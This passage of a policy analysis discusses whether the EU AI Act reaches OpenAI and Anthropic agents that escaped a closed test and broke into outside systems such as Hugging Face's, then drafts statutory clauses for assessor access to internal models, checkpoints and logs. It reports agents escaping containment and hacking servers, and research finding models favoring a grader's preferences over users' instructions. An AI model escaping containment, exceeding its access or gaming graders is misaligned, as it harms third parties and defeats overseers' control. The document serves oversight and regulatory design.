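The European Union's AI Act lets a regulator act without waiting for a victim to sue, but the Act may not cover this kind of testing. The European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their agents got into outside organizations' systems. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring.

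Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Both exclusions seem to favor OpenAI on the prototype, because a few employees used it for research and the company never meant to sell it.

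Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the break-in probably doesn't count as such testing. The Commission could argue that it does, because the agents acted on a real company's servers. But OpenAI had planned a closed test, which the agents escaped by accident, and "testing in real-world conditions" more naturally describes a developer choosing to try out a system in the real world.

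The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had already placed that model on the European market when the July tests began, Article 2(8)'s exemption for testing before release would not cover them. Article 55 also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development and use, as well as from its sale. OpenAI could reply that the version it tested, which had no safeguards, was never on the market, and that the prototype did most of the damage.

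On this reading, the Commission has the strongest case over the model that did less of the hacking. It could still question how OpenAI secures the environment where it tests its commercial models, since the prototype ran there too. As of December 6, the Commission was "currently assessing" the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

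## Statutory wording that would reach internal models and checkpoints

The model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype OpenAI was still testing. For overseers to see such a model before it escapes, a law would have to apply during training, cover the developer's own use of the model and give outside assessors a right to examine the model's files. Six clauses could meet most of these requirements. Much of their wording adapts existing American bills, and legislators could add them to SB 53, the RAISE Act or the FRONTIER Act.

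### Models in training, and their copies

The law first has to define what it covers:

> A "covered model" is a foundation model that a developer has trained, is training or plans to train with more than 10^26 operations. The term includes every saved version from the start of training. It also includes any model that the developer makes by modifying a covered model, or trains in substantial part on a covered model's outputs to have similar abilities.

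The words "plans to train" adapt SB 53's definition of a frontier developer, which counts the computing power a company intends to use. Counting intended computing power in the definition of the model too would prevent a company from arguing, as it can now, that early checkpoints are too small to count.

The last sentence of the definition combines two texts. Under the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, an emergency order also covers later models trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs. The first signed version of New York's *RAISE act* (New York State Senate, 2025) covered smaller models with "similar or equivalent capabilities" if they were expensive enough to train. Such limits keep the definition from covering a spam filter that the company trained on Heron's answers, but it still covers Heron Mini, the cheap copy that New York's amended law leaves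 out.

Under the other clauses, a covered checkpoint brings duties only if staff use it, it marks a milestone in training, or an assessor asks for it. Developers would object that a checkpoint saved an hour into training can do almost nothing, which would be a good objection if every covered file brought duties.

If a company plans a run of 0.9×10^26 operations and later decides to extend it past the threshold, the definition applies from the day of that decision. A company could lie about its plans, but its bookings of computing time would often reveal the lie.

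### Internal use above a stated scale

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that testing before release is standard for products whose main risk is to the consumer. For a model that works inside the company, the duty has to start with use:

> A developer shall assess a covered model's catastrophic risk, adopt safeguards and notify the regulator before using the model internally in a way that (a) has its copies together perform more than 10^21 operations in any seven days, or (b) lets any copy start a training run, modify another model or change the systems that monitor AI models. Use solely to train or reasonably evaluate the same model does not count, unless it tests hacking or loss of control with safeguards off. This exception does not affect duties to report incidents, keep records or give access.

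The exception is California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required a developer to assess whether a model could cause or enable a disaster before using it "for a purpose not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model. It would also have barred that use if the risk was unreasonable.

The word "exclusively" kept a company from exempting Heron's work on billing software by also collecting training data from that work. The word "reasonable" limited how many copies of Heron the company could run and call a test. The exception also covered only the model in use, so having Heron write its successor's training code still triggered the duties. New York's original exception included neither "exclusively" nor "reasonable."

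SB 1047 set no minimum scale, so five researchers who asked Heron to fix a script would have triggered the whole process. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, by contrast, don't define "extensively." Kwon and Casper suggest that a law could apply based on what the model does, such as whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure, or on how much computing power it uses while working. A test based on function fits the risk better but depends on the company's own description. Computing power is easier to check, but a test based on it can cover a harmless use and miss a dangerous one. The model clause uses both tests.

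A language model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. If Heron has 200 billion active parameters and each copy writes 50 tokens a second, the limits work like this:

| Use of Heron | Operations in seven days | Over a limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Five researchers for four hours | 1.4×10^18 | No |
| 50 coding agents all week | 6×10^20 | No |
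| 10,000 coding agents all week | 1.2×10^23 | Yes, under (a), after about 83 minutes |
| One agent that can launch training runs | 1.2×10^19 | Yes, under (b), from the start |

The 10^21 figure is a judgment, and the regulator would need power to lower it as models do more with less computing. In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 ignored whether a developer was using a system in a high-risk setting. Limit (b) partly addresses this objection because it depends on the model's permissions, not its size.

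A broad exception for testing would have excused the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that checks on a final checkpoint could not have caught that incident, which arose much earlier in development. The model clause therefore requires a review before tests of this kind. The company only has to examine its own containment and send a notice, without waiting for permission, which should ease any concern developers may have that the clause discourages the tests most likely to reveal danger. The review might not have stopped the July break-in, since OpenAI thought it had isolated the agents.

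Gradual change needs its own rule. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, even though no single change looked important. A short addition would help:

> The developer shall repeat the assessment when all changes since the last one, taken together, could materially increase the risk.

The company would then have to compare March's model with January's rather than with the previous day's. Because the company would still make the comparison itself, the assessor should be able to challenge the result.

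### Protection in return for a complete list

Under the voluntary bills, a company can submit its public chatbot and leave out its strongest internal model. This clause would make that expensive:

> To qualify for protection, a developer must give the regulator a complete and current list of its covered models, including those that only its staff use. In a negligence suit over injury or property damage from a listed model, the court shall presume that the developer took reasonable care if an assessor reviewed the use at issue before the injury. The plaintiff may rebut the presumption with evidence, including the assessor's reports. A developer that knowingly omits a covered model loses the presumption for all its models while the omission lasts.

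The last sentence would give companies with products the strongest reason to comply, because a developer with millions of customers would lose protection for its products if it hid a prototype. Ohio's HB 628 also penalizes a company that misleads its verifier, but only if the deception was a proximate cause of the injury. The list could be short, with one entry for each training run and one for each version that staff use above the stated scale.

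Suppose the developer lists Heron in January, an assessor reviews its internal use in February, and Heron escapes in March. The presumption would apply to negligence claims from injured patients and to the hospital's claim for ruined equipment. It would not apply to a contract claim, a claim under the computer crime law or a suit by the state. California could therefore have sued OpenAI as it did. The hospital could also use the assessor's reports, which would partly offset its difficulty in getting evidence about an internal model.

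Legislators who share the Consumer Attorneys' dislike of legal shields could replace the presumption with SB 813's rule that an audit is relevant evidence. A compulsory law should require the list, since a company with no products may not want the presumption.

It would be hard to check that a developer's list of models is complete. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four levels of assurance based on how much the auditor must take on trust. Even at the second level, after months of work with direct evidence, an auditor could not detect undisclosed training runs or hidden systems. At the third level, an auditor could find major hidden runs by comparing the computing power a developer reports with its actual records. The paper said this might become feasible in early 2027 if significant investment began soon. Until then, confidence in the list would depend partly on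 a senior officer's signed statement and on employees willing to report a missing model.

### What assessors may examine

> On request, a developer shall let the assessor run, test and fine-tune any selected checkpoint and any version with reduced safeguards. It shall also provide (a) logs of internal use, including the model's written reasoning and any monitoring alerts; (b) the results of all safety tests, including unfinished ones; (c) records of computing use; and (d) private interviews with staff. This list does not limit access to other information reasonably necessary for the assessment.

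The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs access to "systems" and other information "reasonably necessary" for their work. Those words probably cover checkpoints, but a developer could dispute that on two grounds. First, in ordinary speech a system is something that runs, such as a model with its tools and monitoring, while a stored checkpoint is only a file, though the word "materials" may cover it. Second, the developer could argue that the IVO doesn't need checkpoints, because its task is to judge the company's framework, governance, monitoring and handling of risks, and tests of the finished model are enough for that.

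Section 9 of the bill, on state laws, makes the argument harder to settle because it lists access to "model weights" and "evaluation results" among the things a state could no longer require for outside audits. A developer could argue that the drafters could have named weights in the IVO's access clause too and chose not to. The IVO could reply that section 9 shows what the drafters thought an audit normally involves. The IVO's argument seems better, but the developer might delete the checkpoint before a court agreed.

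An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, is more specific about access, and as Kwon and Casper describe it, would let the Energy Department request code, training data and model weights. But the bill's ban on deployment without compliance applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody, so a company could refuse to hand over a purely internal model without facing that ban. Officials also couldn't request a model they didn't know about, so access depends on the list of models.

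Each item in the access clause gives assessors different information. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends testing versions without safeguards because a model's refusals can hide its capabilities. Checkpoints let assessors see when a behavior appeared. For example, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI, which found that models can increasingly favor a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues. An assessor who sees only the finished model cannot trace that trend. Logs and interviews show what the company did with the model, including whether its monitoring covered every internal use.

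### What evaluators can see under current contracts

Developers already grant some of this access voluntarily. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. These companies would therefore find it hard to argue that outsiders can never safely study an unreleased model.

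In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic calls this "employee-like access" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and hopes it will narrow the gap between what evaluators know about its systems and what the company knows. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions.

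That right to redact can be broad. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence.

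Access to a private version of Anthropic's report and other internal data still led to a useful disagreement in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's program gives its evaluators narrower access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and can publish its findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

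Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors. Their work covers training, evaluations and internal deployment, and they may publicly explain the limits on it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week, on-site review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behavior such as deception.

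NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that this appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees but welcomes the pilot because the evaluators are credible and OpenAI hired them voluntarily.

A law could keep the best parts of these contracts, especially the right to publish conclusions and explain limits, but it should change who decides the scope. Under the model clause, the assessor would choose what to examine from the list, and the regulator would receive the full report even if the public version were redacted. Neither the assessor's choice nor the regulator's access would depend on the company being willing to renew a contract.

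### Choosing a few checkpoints from thousands

A long training run can produce thousands of checkpoints, and no assessor could study them all. The law can choose a few by rule:

> The developer shall keep:
>
> (a) the first checkpoint saved after training reaches 0.5×10^26 operations, and after each doubling of that amount;
>
> (b) the last checkpoint from each stage of training; and
>
> (c) each version that staff use above the stated scale or with reduced safeguards.
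>
> The assessor may also request, without notice and up to six times a year, the next checkpoint the developer saves.

Suppose Heron's main training run uses 4.8×10^26 operations, spread evenly over 120 days, and the company saves a checkpoint every hour. That makes 2,880 files. Further training then takes 20 days.

| Checkpoint | Operations so far | Why the developer must keep it |
|---|---|---|
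| Day 13 | 0.5×10^26 | Starting point |
| Day 25 | 1×10^26 | Doubling |
| Day 50 | 2×10^26 | Doubling |
| Day 70 | 2.8×10^26 | Staff use it for 10,000 coding agents |
| Day 100 | 4×10^26 | Doubling |
| Day 120 | 4.8×10^26 | End of the main run |
| Day 140 | 5.3×10^26 | End of further training |
| Day 140, safeguards removed | 5.3×10^26 | Staff use it for security research |

The rule selects six of the 2,880 hourly files, plus two later versions. Doubling is a sensible interval because ability tends to improve more evenly with each doubling of computing power than with each fixed increase. It also keeps the number of selected files manageable, since a training run ten times as large would add only three more doubling points.

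If each file takes up 4 terabytes, storing all eight (32 terabytes) would cost less than $1,000 a month at ordinary cloud prices, before any extra security. Review costs far more than storage. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. Separate audits of all 2,880 files would therefore cost at least $864 million. Auditing only the eight selected files would cost $2.4 million to $4.8 million, and an assessor could probably save money by studying several together.

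The main weakness of examining only selected checkpoints is that a dangerous ability may appear between them. If an assessor finds it on day 100 but not on day 50, and the company has deleted the checkpoints in between, nobody can trace when it appeared. The law could require the developer to keep one checkpoint a day until the assessor has examined the next milestone. Storing 50 days of checkpoints would still cost less than $5,000 a month. The unannounced requests would also make it harder for a company to prepare only the checkpoints it knows an assessor will see.

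### Deadlines, storage and refusals

> The developer shall grant access within three working days. It shall keep each selected checkpoint for three years after the end of training or the checkpoint's last use, whichever is later. Assessors shall work on the developer's premises and may not remove weights. They shall report any refusal or unreasonable delay to the regulator within seven days. The developer may ask a judge to review a request before any penalty begins, but must preserve the material in the meantime. An unjustified refusal carries a penalty of up to 0.1% of the developer's yearly AI spending for each day it continues.

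Existing texts require companies to keep documents but not models. New York's original act required developers to keep detailed test records for as long as a model was deployed, plus five years. The FRONTIER Act requires developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years, but it doesn't include a breach of that duty among the violations that carry penalties. Under either text, a developer could probably show an assessor old test results after deleting the model that produced them.

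Keeping the weights would let another assessor repeat the test. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO's assessment report must describe any material limit on the IVO's access, but that report could be up to six months away. A seven-day notice would reach officials while the model was probably still in use. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. If the developer withheld Heron's logs, the assessor would report that it could not confirm the safeguards worked.

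Kwon and Casper suggest scaling penalties to revenue, but this works badly for a lab that sells little. Aspen, the invented lab, earned $20 million over three years and spent $8 billion on AI. A maximum daily penalty of 0.1% of its average yearly revenue would be less than $7,000, while 0.1% of its average yearly AI spending would be about $2.7 million. Kwon and Casper also suggest barring outside releases until internal use complies, which would put pressure on a company with products but not on one that never planned to release anything.

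### Theft and trade secrets

Developers reasonably worry that more access creates more chances for theft. Kwon and Casper note that an internal model can be more valuable than anything the company has released, which makes it a target for foreign governments. The sample clauses would also require companies to keep versions without safeguards, which a thief could use immediately.

On-site work reduces this risk. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer require its annual compliance auditor to review materials on its premises, and lets it restrict copying and even note-taking. A ban on copying weights makes sense, but a ban on notes would make it hard to write an accurate report. Assessors could instead keep their notes on company computers in a secure room, as long as company staff couldn't read them. Stored checkpoints should be encrypted and kept offline, and the assessor's access should be logged.

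Technical methods may eventually let assessors test a model without seeing its weights. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using protected areas of Nvidia chips, but only on small systems not used commercially. A law passed now would have to rely mainly on locked rooms, background checks and penalties for leaks.

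Trade secrets raise a slightly different problem, because an assessor who never copies a file can still remember a training method. The risk is greater if the same firm works for several competing developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests dividing sensitive information among separate teams and restricting moves between auditing and industry jobs. The law could also bar individual assessors from working on a competing developer's models for a year. Even this would make experts scarcer and more expensive, so a full ban on serving rivals would probably go too far while so few firms are qualified.

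### Constitutional limits on inspection

A compulsory law would let outsiders search a company's files and enter its offices, so developers would probably challenge it under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Using private assessors would not avoid the problem, because in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railroads carried out under federal rules.

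The most useful precedent for drafters is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). The Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, because owners could not seek review by a neutral decision-maker before being punished for refusing. The model clause provides for such a review. Courts allow inspections without one in a few closely regulated industries, but in *Patel* the Court named only liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards, and a court might be reluctant to add AI. An unannounced request for the next checkpoint can still work, because the developer must preserve the file while the judge decides.

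Developers could also argue that the law takes their property without compensation. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken farm owners' property by letting union organizers onto their land. But it treated ordinary health and safety inspections differently, along with access that government requires in exchange for a license or similar benefit. An assessment for catastrophic risk is much more like a safety inspection than a union organizer's visit.

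Publishing trade secrets is riskier. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that government may owe compensation if it promises to keep a company's data confidential and then discloses it. The law should therefore state in advance what the regulator may publish, and exclude weights and training methods from what it may publish.

The duty to write a risk assessment could face a free-speech challenge. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make online businesses report on whether their services might expose children to harmful content. A frontier developer's objection looks weaker, because most catastrophic risks concern what a model might do rather than the lawful opinions it might express. A duty to hand over logs and checkpoints is safer still from such a challenge, because they already exist and the company doesn't have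 to give an opinion to provide them.

A voluntary scheme avoids most of these challenges because the developer agrees to inspection in return for legal protection. But Aspen could decline the offer and keep running its models without inspection, so a legislature that wants to reach such a lab will probably have to make access compulsory and defend the law in court.
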